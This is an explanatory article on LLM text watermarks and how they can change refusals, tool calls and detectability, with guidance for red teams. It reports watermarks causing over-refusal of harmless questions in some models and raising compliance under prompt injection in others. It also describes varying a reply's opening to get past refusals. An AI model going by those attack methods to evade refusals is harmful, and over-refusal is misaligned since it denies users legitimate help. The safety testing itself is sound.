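A non-distortionary watermark leaves the token probabilities unchanged on average over all possible keys. Omidi and colleagues note that SynthID can run in either a distortionary or a non-distortionary form. It is non-distortionary when each contest has two candidates. With three, "Sure" would win 66 percent of the time when it alone scored 1, and 3 percent when "Sorry" alone did. Its average probability over all keys would rise from 30 to 32 percent. An operator may accept this distortion because larger contests give a stronger watermark.

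A watermark can preserve the model's probabilities for each token, averaged over keys, and still change the probabilities of whole replies. Suppose the same four tokens occur twice in a reply, and each time the model then chooses between the same two words with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. Without a watermark, the two choices match 58 percent of the time. With a 30-layer watermark and no protection against repeats, the same scores apply both times, so the choices match about 98 percent of the time, even though each choice still averages 70 to 30 over keys.

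Skipping the watermark on the second occurrence fixes this. SynthID can then be non-distortionary for a single sequence, which means that

average over keys of P(reply | prompt, key) = P(reply | prompt)

for every possible reply, where the right-hand side is the model's own probability without a watermark. Google's version remembers a limited number of past contexts, so a context that recurs after dropping out of that memory gets the watermark again.

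The software can extend the guarantee to several replies by storing contexts from one reply to the next. Even the chance of two identical replies would then, on average, match that of the unwatermarked model. But common phrases would soon lose their watermark, because their contexts would already be stored. Dathathri and colleagues used the single-sequence form in their experiments and accepted some loss of diversity between replies.

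None of these guarantees applies to a single fixed key. An operator may use the same key for months, and its users then get that key's tilted probabilities. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026), a blog post, calculates that one layer can change a word's probability from 5 percent to anything between 0.25 and 9.75 percent. The post argues that this does no harm to quality, because ordinary software also picks words with a generator whose seed determines its output, and nobody considers that a defect.

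The argument is convincing for the quality of one reply. In a long reply, the context changes with every token, so the watermark's biases vary and mostly cancel out. The argument is less convincing across replies. An ordinary random number generator produces new numbers when the user asks again, but the watermark assigns the same scores whenever the same context recurs under the same key. Contexts are most likely to recur at the beginning of a reply, where refusals usually start.

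### Why openings may share one tilt

In Feng and colleagues' published algorithm, the software uses only generated text as context, so the context is empty at the first token of every reply. The scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" at that point therefore don't depend on what the user has asked.

Another implementation might fill the gap with the end of the prompt. That may not help, because a chat prompt usually ends with the control tokens that open the assistant's turn. Four or more of these tokens fill SynthID's default window, and the scores are again the same for every request. The shared tilt can last several more tokens, since replies that begin with the same words have the same context until they diverge.

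Testers should check which context their software uses. Hugging Face's version of SynthID has an option, off by default, to skip the first few calls. It also has a debugging mode that replaces the model's logits with equal ones before applying the watermark. Any differences between tokens then come from the watermark, so a tester can run the first step on several unrelated prompts and see whether the differences are the same each time.

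If the scores don't depend on the prompt, a key with many layers acts like a cutoff in the two-token example. Each layer raises the refusal probability for every prompt, lowers it for every prompt, or leaves it unchanged, and it never changes how the prompts rank by refusal probability. After 30 layers, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the model almost always answers "Sorry" to prompts that started above the cutoff and "Sure" to those below it.

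The cutoff depends on the key. Without a watermark, the model opens its reply to the burglary request with "Sorry" 88 percent of the time. With a cutoff of 0.9, it would usually open with "Sure" for as long as the operator kept that key. With a cutoff of 0.2, it would refuse that request and many milder ones almost every time. Comparing watermarked and unwatermarked refusal rates under one key could therefore show a large increase or decrease, even though the watermark is non-distortionary.

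In practice, a refusal can start with "Sorry", "I", "Unfortunately" or many other tokens, each with its own scores, and a key that suppresses one may favour another. Reasoning models usually begin with neutral words, so the tilt on their first token does little to predict whether they will refuse. The effect should be strongest in models that have one or two stock refusals.

### Repeated requests under one key

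The table shows how often two replies to the borderline request would open with the same word under the same key, averaged over keys. This assumes that each method watermarks the first word and that the context is the same both times.

| Method | Chance of the same opening word |
| --- | --- |
| No watermark | 58% |
| SynthID, 1 layer | 62% |
| SynthID, 2 layers | 66% |
| SynthID, 10 layers | about 85% |
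| SynthID, 30 layers | about 98% |
| Gumbel-max watermark | 100% |

If a model has a 5 percent chance of complying with a request, 20 tries without a watermark have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Under a Gumbel-max watermark, all 20 replies are the same, so the chance is 5 percent on average over keys. With one layer of SynthID, the chance is about 55 percent if the first word settles the outcome, and more layers lower it further. The average success rate for a single try is 5 percent in every case.

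A test that samples one prompt many times can therefore look more precise than it is. Under one layer of SynthID, the true compliance rate for the borderline request is 9, 30 or 51 percent, depending on the key. With 100 replies under one key, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The standard deviation between keys is about 15 points, and collecting more replies under the same key doesn't reduce it. With many layers, it approaches 46 points. A tester who wants the average over keys has to repeat the test with several keys and treat the replies under each key as a cluster, like several wordings of one request.

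Testing only the production key measures the risk that users face while that key is in use. The risk may be different after the operator changes the key.

The loss of diversity also makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by repeating the same request, but the attacker can easily get around this by asking the model to begin with a particular date or greeting. The new opening changes the context for the words that follow, which produces new scores. Red teams that want to know what a persistent attacker could achieve should vary the opening instead of resending the same prompt.

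Window length affects how often scores recur. In their tests, Feng and colleagues used only the previous token as SynthID's context, so the word after "I" would get the same scores in any reply, except for repeats that the software skips. Their method, Cocktail, adds a second watermark that uses the whole reply so far as context. Its scores seldom recur after two replies diverge, but it has no context for the first token either.

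### TextSeal's second key

Sander and colleagues at Meta designed TextSeal to keep the strong signal of the Gumbel-max watermark without always giving the same reply to the same prompt. TextSeal uses two secret keys. For each token, it chooses the second key with probability α and the first otherwise, then uses the chosen key to pick the token by the Gumbel-max rule. Each key preserves the model's probabilities on average, so switching between them at random does too.

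With α at 0, TextSeal is an ordinary Gumbel-max watermark. Two replies to the borderline request would open with the same word about 92 percent of the time at the default α of 0.1, and 79 percent of the time at the maximum of 0.5. Any given context has at most two possible next tokens, one from each key, however many times a tester asks. If both keys give "Sorry", the reply never opens with "Sure". Whole replies can still vary a lot, because one early difference changes the context for every later token.

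To compare TextSeal and SynthID on diversity and detectability, Sander and colleagues generated 400-token answers to 1,000 questions with Qwen 3.5-27B. They varied α from 0 to 0.5 for TextSeal and the number of layers from 2 to 20 for SynthID. At any given level of diversity, TextSeal's watermark was easier to detect than SynthID's.

The comparison reflects differences in the detectors as well as in how the two methods choose words. TextSeal's detector used a second language model to estimate which tokens had been hard to predict and gave them more weight. In a separate experiment with Gumbel-max watermarks, this weighting alone often strengthened detection by several orders of magnitude. Sander and colleagues scored SynthID with a simpler statistical test instead of its own trained detector because, they explain, the trained detector doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of false alarms and they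 couldn't reproduce its published performance. TextSeal may still be the better design, but part of its measured lead probably comes from the detector.

TextSeal can also work with speculative decoding. It uses the first key for the draft model's proposals and the second for the replacements after a rejection, so the acceptance rate sets α. Across three model sizes, the large model accepted 29 to 46 percent of proposals, and the watermark didn't change that rate. But the variety of replies then depends partly on the draft model. A test without speculative decoding, or with a different draft model, would mix the keys in different proportions.

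Sander and colleagues acknowledge that TextSeal makes answers less diverse in exchange for a watermark that is easier to detect. This could matter to people who generate many answers and keep the best, and also to a red team looking for the worst. Sander and colleagues suggest that the loss may be small for modern reasoning models, because training has already made their replies less varied, but they haven't measured it across model families.

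## Does watermarking change what models refuse and what agents do?

A non-distortionary watermark leaves the chance of a refusal unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, but a product's users only see output generated with the key its operator chose. Google and Anthropic both say watermarking makes no practical difference to what people read. Outside researchers have measured effects on refusals, medical reasoning and tool calls, mostly in small open models and sometimes with stronger watermarks than the one Anthropic describes.

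### What thumbs ratings can detect

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026) states that the company's version of SynthID-Text has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's output. Anthropic's internal tests found no effect on the text's content, creativity or readability. The post gives no figures from these tests and doesn't mention refusals or tool calls.

Anthropic compares the watermark to a Monopoly game in which players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of dice. The comparison is fair for a single game, but under a fixed key, every game that opened with the same moves would get the same next roll.

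The post also cites two tests by Google DeepMind. In a controlled study, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. In a live trial, the company served a watermarked model to part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The trial covered nearly 20 million responses, according to Tech Trenches' *Claude Watermark*, and found no statistically significant difference.

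A trial of that size could probably detect a small drop in the quality of ordinary answers. It is much weaker evidence about refusals, because few people ask a chatbot for harmful help. Those who do may also give misleading ratings, since someone who wants burglary instructions is likely to rate a harmful answer above a refusal.

A hypothetical example shows how much such a trial could miss. Suppose Google split 20 million responses evenly, 1 percent of them got a thumbs up, and one request in 10,000 was harmful. Each half would contain 1,000 harmful requests and about 100,000 thumbs up. If the watermark made the model comply with 125 more of those harmful requests, a rise of 12.5 percentage points, and every one of those users clicked thumbs up, the thumbs-up total for the watermarked half would rise by only 125. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by several hundred,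 so the trial would miss the increase in compliance.

Users also rate the text they read, but an agent's tool calls often run unread. The trial supports Google DeepMind's (2024) claim that SynthID doesn't compromise text quality. That claim also covers accuracy, which is better tested on questions with known answers.

### Less safe in some models, more cautious in others

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters under two watermarks: the green-list watermark, which adds a bonus to favoured tokens, and the Gumbel-max watermark, which replaces the random numbers used in sampling. It measured truthfulness, unsafe replies, and how often models refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Without the refusal measure, a model that refused every question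 would be scored as perfectly safe.

The direction of the effect depended on the model. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe replies with a watermark, but its refusals of harmless questions rose by 14.2 percent with the green-list watermark and 43.5 percent with Gumbel-max. Qwen2-7B's refusals of harmless questions fell by 7.0 and 9.1 percent, and its unsafe replies rose by 1.2 and 3.9 percent. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe replies, while their refusals of harmless questions hardly changed. Verma and colleagues call a shift toward unsafe replies "guard attenuation" and a shift toward excessive refusal "guard amplification".

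Larger models were not reliably less affected by watermarking. Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, truthfulness fell at every size. On safety measures, the larger models were less sensitive to the green-list watermark but more sensitive to Gumbel-max.

The Gumbel-max results are puzzling because that watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys. Unless the implementation breaks this guarantee, a rise of 43.5 percent can't be the watermark's average effect on single replies. Verma and colleagues explain that the watermark restricts the randomness of sampling and so changes which reply the model gives. That can account for a large shift under one key, particularly if the key favours a common refusal opening, but other keys should then produce shifts in the opposite direction. The figure is better evidence of how far one configuration can shift Phi-3-Mini's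 behaviour than of the usual effect of a Gumbel-max watermark. The green-list watermark doesn't guarantee that average probabilities stay the same, so its effects could persist from key to key.

These tests ran at temperature 1. Appreciable harm appeared only above about 0.6, which makes sense because a lower temperature gives the watermark fewer chances to change which token is chosen.

Their remedy is to generate several watermarked replies and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n replies beats the average by

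| Replies generated | Expected gain of the best one |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 8 | 1.42σ |

In the experiments, two to four replies were enough to restore most of what was lost to the watermark, and the detector still worked. Going from four replies to eight doubles the generation compute and helps less than going from two to four. The method doesn't work with an ordinary Gumbel-max watermark, which gives the same reply every time, so Verma and colleagues had to add some randomness to it and give up the guarantee.

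Picking the best of several replies would improve an unwatermarked model too, so a watermarked reply chosen this way could beat a single unwatermarked reply even if the method hasn't removed the watermark's effect. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of candidates. The method also works less well if the candidates are alike. Under a SynthID key with many layers, four replies to a borderline request may all open with "Sure", which leaves the reward model no refusal to choose.

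### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Small errors are easier to see in medicine, where one wrong word can change a diagnosis. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested five watermarks on 11 language models and seven models that also read images, using 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams and 2,000 harder questions with images. The detailed comparison used each watermark at the lowest strength at which its detector caught at least 99 percent of watermarked answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unwatermarked ones.

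Accuracy mostly stayed close to the unwatermarked level. A separate judge model also checked the reasoning for faults such as invented terms, misused terms and contradictions. On Phi-4, the rate of correct answers with at least one such fault rose from 11.4 to 26.3 percent under a distortionary form of SynthID. The table gives the changes for Phi-4 in percentage points.

| Watermark | Accuracy | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
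| --- | --- | --- |
| DiPmark | −0.9 | +3.6 |
| Gumbel-max | −2.5 | +6.5 |
| Green-list | −0.7 | +9.5 |
| PPL | −8.6 | +9.6 |
| SynthID, distortionary | −3.2 | +14.9 |

The PPL watermark picks the tokens its key favours while limiting how unlikely the text can become. It mainly caused misspellings, while SynthID and the green-list watermark caused more invented and misused terms. One watermarked answer referred to "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels.

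A physician who didn't know which answers were watermarked checked 650 of the judge's items. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the physician and the judge scored 0.75 on invented terms but only 0.42 on misused ones, so the finding about invented terms is better supported.

Llama-3.1-70B was stable under all five watermarks at this strength, while two medical models of the same size each got worse under at least one. With SynthID, quality matched the unwatermarked model until the watermark was strong enough for the detector to catch about 90 percent of answers, then declined. The rise to 26.3 percent therefore reflects a strong setting of a distortionary watermark. Anthropic describes a watermark that changes only the source of the randomness, so the figure is a poor guide to how watermarking would affect Claude.

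DiPmark comes closer because it is non-distortionary. Its 3.6-point rise on Phi-4, one of the most affected models, was small but statistically significant. Rieff and colleagues point out that the non-distortion guarantee holds over many keys, not for the single key they used.

On MedGemma-4B, between 32 and 38 percent of paired answers also contained seriously different diagnostic reasoning. The rate was 35 percent even under DiPmark, which barely increased the model's rate of invented terms. This measure is harder to interpret because ordinary sampling could account for much of the disagreement, and the main results don't give the rate for two unwatermarked runs.

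To see how errors spread, the researchers gave models the beginning of an answer to three of the image questions. With a green-list or PPL watermark, the models were more likely to follow misleading openings than without one, and accuracy fell by 14 to 25 points. Three questions are weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the burglary example, in which a reply that opens with "Sure" rarely becomes a refusal.

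In reasoning models, the effect of a watermark depended on where it began. A green-list watermark on the whole output made the reasoning less efficient and less precise. At the strongest setting, the output grew by 36 to 69 percent, as the models went back over points they had already settled. A watermark on the final answer alone caused no measurable harm to performance. Ri and colleagues found that refusals in reasoning models seem to be mostly decided before or early in the reasoning. A watermark that starts at the final answer should therefore not change most refusals, though the medical tests didn't measure this.

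### Lasso Security's test of refusals and tool calls

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published in September 2026 by company researcher Andrea Siposova. It uses "sampling drift" to mean changes in a model's behaviour caused by changing how the software samples tokens. The watermark tested was SynthID in its non-distortionary form.

*Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Siposova used Hugging Face's unmodified SynthID code, with 30 layers and a memory of 1,024 past contexts. Siposova ran each prompt through a model twice, once with the watermark and once without. The seed, batch and generation order were the same both times, which removes the rounding differences that batch size can cause.

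The tool-call experiment tested seven models of up to 32 billion parameters: Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-3.2-8B, two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 3 models. They answered questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that the runs used temperatures of 0.001, 0.7 and 1.0, and that six of the seven models scored lower with the watermark.

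The drops in accuracy were not dramatic, according to Computertrends' *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, a Czech report on the study. Some calls changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the average hid part of the change. Phi-4's churn between the watermarked and unwatermarked runs was 16.8 percent.

Blanco explains that a watermark is more likely to change a tool call's arguments than the rest of the call. The braces, field names and function names are easy to predict, so the watermark is unlikely to change them. The model may be less certain about a search query, a file path or a recipient. In Blanco's invented example, an agent has to email a report to a client, and several addresses appear in the conversation. The watermark could lead the agent to pick the wrong address, and the call would still be correctly formed.

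Anthropic argues that its watermark has a negligible effect on code because it doesn't act where only one word will do. That is true when the model is nearly certain of the word, but when the model is uncertain, the watermark can affect the choice, however much is at stake. If the model gives two addresses probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the watermark can determine which one it picks, even though only one is right. Ordinary sampling would also pick the less likely address 40 percent of the time, so the watermark doesn't create this risk. With a fixed key, however, it can make the model repeat the same mistake whenever the same context recurs.

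To test refusals, Siposova sent the models harmful requests with and without prompt injection. Computertrends describes the injection as an attempt to get the model to ignore its safety rules, which is close to what other researchers call a jailbreak. The watermark had a relatively small effect on plain requests and a larger one under injection, where several models answered more often. In Gemma-3-27b, compliance rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

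Accounts of the study differ on how many models it tested. Хакер's *Из-за водяных знаков LLM могут стать уязвимее к промпт-инжектам* (2026), a Russian magazine article, reports that six models received the harmful requests, and Lasso Security's own summary line also gives six. The most likely explanation is that the refusal experiment used six models and the tool-call experiment used seven.

Blanco also reports that Gemma-3-27b's churn under prompt injection "rose" from 6.0 to 23.5 percent. The first figure is probably for plain harmful requests and the second for the same requests with an injection, which would fit the small and large effects that Computertrends describes. But 6.0 percent could also be the churn between two unwatermarked runs. That would make the result much stronger, because the watermark would then account for most of the 23.5 percent.

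### How much churn would a new seed have caused?

If the 6.0 percent refers to plain requests, the churn alone doesn't show that the watermark did anything unusual. Averaged over keys, a non-distortionary watermark should cause the same churn as a new seed, which is 2r(1 − r) for a prompt that the model refuses with probability r.

Siposova's runs shared a seed, but this doesn't remove the problem. With 30 layers, the watermark key largely determines which likely word is chosen, so turning the watermark on replaces the random draw much as a new seed would.

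An injection could raise churn by itself. By the same formula, if Gemma refused every plain request with probability 97 percent, the expected churn would be about 6 percent. If the injection lowered that probability to 86 percent, the expected churn would be about 24 percent. An injection that weakens refusals could therefore produce churn close to the reported figures even if the watermark favoured neither refusal nor compliance. This is only a rough check, because the probability of refusal varies between real prompts.

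Lasso Security found that, on some models, the watermark caused more churn than a change of temperature did. But if the temperature runs also shared a seed, the comparison was uneven. In the burglary example, "Sorry" has a probability of 88 percent at temperature 1 and about 95 percent at 0.7. Runs at the two temperatures would differ on 6.5 percent of draws with the same random numbers and on 16 percent with separate ones. A 30-layer watermark at temperature 1 would differ from the unwatermarked model on about 21 percent of draws, averaged over keys. With a shared seed, the watermark would therefore look about three times as disruptive as the temperature change, mostly because it replaces the random numbers.

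The net shift is stronger evidence, because reseeding should cause changes in both directions. If the 12.5-point rise and the 23.5 percent churn come from the same comparison, 18 percent of prompts changed from refusal to compliance and 5.5 percent from compliance to refusal. With 200 prompts, those would be 36 and 11 prompts, giving a McNemar statistic of 13.3, which chance would produce about three times in 10,000. The true odds are less extreme because 12.5 points is the largest shift among several models and settings, but sampling noise would still be an unlikely explanation.

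It would still be a result about particular keys. Siposova found that the effect depends on the key, and *Les LLM réagissent différemment aux instructions génératives nuisibles*, which translates part of the study's closing discussion into French, states that changing the key alone could alter the results. If the watermark works as designed, keys that make Gemma more compliant must be balanced by others that make it less so. If the net shift varied between keys with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over three keys would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take 16 keys.

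A 12.5-point increase in compliance under attack would still make a product that uses such a key less safe for its users, and a different key might avoid the increase. But the Gemma result doesn't show that SynthID makes models more compliant in general.

The tool-call result also warrants caution. If the watermark were as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it, at least six of seven models would score lower 6 percent of the time, and at least six would move in the same direction 12.5 percent of the time. These percentages assume the models are independent, which isn't fully true. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, as do the two Qwen3 models, so the same key favours the same tokens in both models in each pair.

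The runs at temperature 0.001 could help separate the explanations. At that setting, the watermark should change almost nothing except where two tokens are tied, so a clear fall in scores would point to a software fault rather than the random choices of a key.

### From small open models to Claude

Siposova didn't test Claude or Anthropic's version of the watermark. Large models may be more certain of their refusals and tool calls, in which case the watermark would change fewer of them. Llama-3.1-70B's stability in the medical tests offers some support for this, but the medical models of the same size did worse, and the larger Qwen2.5 models were more sensitive to Gumbel-max.

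The study also doesn't show an agent doing harm. It measured refusals and tool calls in separate experiments, and Lasso Security acknowledges in the French translation that it didn't test the two failures together. The tool-call benchmark used single requests, so it doesn't show what happens over a long task. If each call independently had a 16.8 percent chance of changing, a task with ten calls would have an 84 percent chance of including at least one changed call. But a changed call may be better or worse, and a new seed would also change many calls.

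Lasso Security sells red-teaming and protection against prompt injection, so it gains business if developers decide that every watermark needs a new round of safety tests. Its baselines therefore deserve close scrutiny, but the measurements are still worth considering because they rely on public code and open models, so others can repeat them. The company's conclusions are also milder than some headlines. According to Хакер, Siposova doesn't claim that watermarks make models unsafe.

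Anthropic's post appeared a month before the study and doesn't address its findings. Anthropic's evidence is about text quality and Lasso Security's is about refusals and actions, so both could be correct. A watermark could preserve the quality of millions of ordinary answers while changing some of the rare decisions in which a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply.

Outsiders would struggle to test whether watermarking changes Claude's behavior. Tech Trenches notes that users can't switch the watermark off on the models that support it, so they can't run the same prompts with and without it. According to Anthropic's support page, output from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. A red team that sets one of these models to temperature zero may therefore be testing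 it without the watermark that most users get. Comparing that run with one at the default settings wouldn't isolate the watermark's effect, because the temperature would also differ.

Anthropic could run the comparison itself. The test would need harmful requests with and without prompt injection, realistic tool-use tasks, several watermarking keys including the one used in production, and pairs of unwatermarked runs with different seeds to measure how much answers vary without a watermark.

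## How can a red team check that a text watermark works?

A watermark that doesn't affect refusals or tool calls can still fail at its purpose, which is to let someone with the key recognise the model's text. Users wouldn't notice the failure, because they can't see the watermark. A red team has to run text through the detector and know how much text is needed for a reliable result.

### Reading a detection score

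SynthID-Text gives each token a pseudorandom 0 or 1 in every layer and favours tokens with more 1s. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a simple detector that recomputes these values and averages them:

score = (1 / mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of layers, and gₗ(xₜ) is the value of token t in layer l. Text without the watermark should score about 0.50, because each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

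Suppose a 200-token answer scores 0.52 under a 30-layer watermark. The score is an average of 200 × 30 = 6,000 values, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the values are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.5 / √6,000, or about 0.0065, and

(0.52 − 0.50) / 0.0065 ≈ 3.1 standard errors

Text without the watermark would score that high about once in 1,000 times.

Testers usually choose the false-positive rate first and work out the threshold from it. In their theoretical analysis of SynthID-Text, Omidi and colleagues give the formula

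threshold = 0.5 + z / (2√(mT))

where z is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The threshold for 200 tokens and 30 layers is then 0.515, and the example passes. At one false positive in a million, z is 4.75 and the threshold rises to 0.531, so the same answer fails. A text that kept the same average of 0.52 would need about 470 tokens to pass.

The independence assumption is reasonable for unwatermarked text as long as no five-token sequence (a token and the four before it) occurs twice, because a repeated sequence produces the same values again. If everything in the example occurred twice, only 3,000 of the 6,000 values would be independent, and the result would shrink from 3.1 to 2.2 standard errors. A detector that counted repeats as new evidence would raise too many false alarms on contracts, song lyrics and other repetitive writing. The detector should count each sequence once,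 and the test set should include repetitive texts.

In watermarked text, the layers all act on the same choice of token, so their values may not be independent. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) warn in *Watermarking* against assuming independence with more than one layer. The threshold is still valid because it depends only on unwatermarked text, but testers have to measure the detection rate instead of calculating it.

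### Why some text carries almost no signal

A tournament layer can favour one token over another only when the two candidates differ. Let C be the chance that two independent draws from the model's probabilities give the same token. In the first layer, the chance that the chosen token has a value of 1 is

1/2 + (1 − C) / 4

If the model gives "Sorry" a 70 percent probability and "Sure" 30 percent, C is 0.58 and the chance is 60.5 percent. If it gives "Sorry" 99 percent, the chance is 50.5 percent, which makes the text hard to tell from unwatermarked text. Text has low entropy when the model is nearly certain of each word, as in sums, famous titles and much computer code.

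Greedy decoding also removes the signal, even when several tokens are plausible, because it always picks the most probable one. Setting top-k to 1 has the same effect, as does setting top-p so low that only one token remains.

The table uses the burglary example, with logits of 2 for "Sorry" and 0 for "Sure". The last column gives the text length at which a detector would find 95 percent of marked texts with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The calculation applies a planning formula from Delbianco and colleagues to a one-layer watermark and assumes that every token offers the same choice.

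| Setting | Chance of a 1 in the first layer | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 50% | no length is enough |
| Temperature 0.5 | 50.9% | about 50,000 |
| Temperature 1 | 55.2% | about 1,400 |
| Temperature 2 | 59.8% | about 410 |

Adding layers reduces the length of text needed for detection, and real text mixes predictable and less predictable words. But the required length grows with the inverse square of the signal, so a modest drop in temperature can make a working watermark undetectable in a typical reply. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer words. Detection rates from small open models may therefore be too optimistic for the largest commercial ones.

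### Giving early layers more weight

Each layer uses up some of the model's uncertainty and leaves less for the next. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the chosen token has a value of 1 about 60.5 percent of the time in the first layer, 54 percent in the eleventh and 50.5 percent in the thirtieth. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the signal per layer falls in this way for every existing distortion-free watermark built from stacked layers.

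A plain average gives every layer equal weight, so noisy layers can make a watermark harder to detect even though the watermark is no weaker. For example, if the values in the first ten layers of a 200-token text average 0.54, that average is 3.6 standard errors above chance. Adding 20 layers of pure noise lowers the overall average to 0.513, which is only 2.1 standard errors above chance.

Omidi and colleagues proved that this happens to SynthID-Text in general. With the plain average, the detection rate rises as the operator adds layers, peaks, and then falls towards the false-positive rate. Real detectors therefore give early layers more weight. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes one version whose weights fall linearly from 10 in the first layer to 1 in the last.

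Another solution is a Bayesian detector, which estimates how likely the observed values are with and without the watermark. Omidi and colleagues found that adding layers never lowers its detection rate, though the benefit levels off and the calculation takes longer. The trained version, which Sander and colleagues avoided, has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

A trained detector can also respond to the model that wrote the text as well as the watermark. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich point out that the SynthID-Text detector's watermarked training examples come from one model and its unwatermarked examples come from people. They argue that the detector responds to the combination of the watermark and that model. A red team should therefore also test the detector on unwatermarked text from the same model. If it flags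 much of that text, it is partly detecting the model rather than the watermark.

### Claude's coverage, setting by setting

Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks in December 2026. The watermark is meant to appear in the Claude app, Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Claude Tag and the API. It should also appear when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, except for Opus 3, which the page listed only for Anthropic's own services.

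According to a footnote, the six older models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6) may not reliably carry the watermark if a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anthropic gives no reason. The loss of signal at low temperature is a separate problem that would affect any model whose users can lower the temperature.

A red team that tested all 19 models at their default settings could find the watermark every time and still miss this gap. To find the gap, the team has to change each of the three settings separately. Testing the six models on Anthropic's own service alone would take 24 batches, with one default batch and three changed batches per model.

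A slight change in temperature is more informative than a large one. At temperature zero, this kind of watermark would leave almost no signal even if the software applied it perfectly, so a negative result would not help test the footnote. If lowering the temperature by a few hundredths hardly alters the text but sharply cuts the detection rate, the software has probably stopped applying the mark.

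"May not reliably" could also mean that only some answers lack the mark. If one in ten lacked it, a tester would need 29 answers for a 95 percent chance of including at least one unmarked answer. The detector will also miss some marked answers, so the tester should compare each batch's detection rate with the rate at default settings.

Each cloud host needs its own batch because its sampling software may differ, as Anthropic's token-selection bugs of 2025 showed. The tester should send the same requests for long prose to every product. Otherwise, a low detection rate in Claude Code might only mean that the product writes mostly code.

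Some products give only short replies, but the tester can pool them if the detector returns scores. A 20-token reply that scores 0.52 is about one standard error above chance, which is weak evidence of a watermark. If a hundred such replies average 0.52, that average is nearly ten standard errors above chance. Many of the replies will open with the same words, so the tester should count each repeated sequence only once.

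### Detection rates by length, language and kind of text

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags every text will catch all the watermarked ones. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) fixed the false-positive rate at 1 percent and set a separate threshold for each text length. It used the public SynthID-Text code in its non-distortionary form, with a plain-average detector, on replies to 500 open-ended questions and solutions to 364 programming problems.

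| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Detected prose, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that a marked text outscores an unmarked one, prose | 78% | 82% |
| Chance that a marked text outscores an unmarked one, code | 55% | 57% |

The detector barely worked on code, since random guessing would score 50 percent in the last two rows. Code gives the model fewer choices, and the programs were short. Fewer than 1 percent of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. When both runs used the same seed, 25 to 31 percent of programs were identical with and without the watermark.

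The study also checked the watermark for side effects, using a second unwatermarked run with a new seed as a control. The watermark changed prose quality no more than the new seed did. It lowered the test pass rate of Llama's programs by 3.1 percentage points and had no measurable effect on that of Gemma's.

Google DeepMind's own detection rate for 400-token texts was much higher, at 85 percent with the same false-positive rate. Omidi and colleagues attribute that figure to a Bayesian detector on Gemma 7B. The model, questions and detector all differed from those in the later study, so neither number predicts the detection rate for Claude. A red team has to test the operator's own detector and model together.

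Google DeepMind's test used 1,500 watermarked and 10,000 unwatermarked texts. Using more unwatermarked texts makes sense because the threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 1 percent of them. In a sample of 500, only five texts would score above the threshold, and one unusual text could shift it noticeably.

Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text works consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of watermarks in 11 languages that found both quality and detectability varied. To test this, a red team has to have the model write in each language directly, because translating its English answers would replace the marked words. Languages also differ in how many tokens they need for the same content, so the team should compare both texts of equal token length and answers to the same question.

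### What an "uncertain" verdict is for

With a single threshold, a detector must classify every text as watermarked or unwatermarked, even when the evidence fits both. Google's public detector uses two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for scores between them. Dathathri and colleagues found that a detector can reach a chosen error rate by giving no verdict on uncertain texts.

Delbianco and colleagues propose setting separate error rates for wrongly attributing a text to a model and for missing a marked text, since the first error is usually worse. Their method compares each text's score with those of a reference set of marked texts and a reference set of unmarked texts. The detector gives a verdict only if the score is plausible for one set and implausible for the other. A score that is implausible for both is also inconclusive, but it may mean that the key has changed or the software versions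 don't match. The reference texts should resemble the tested one in language, length, decoding settings and key period. An error rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 texts in each set.

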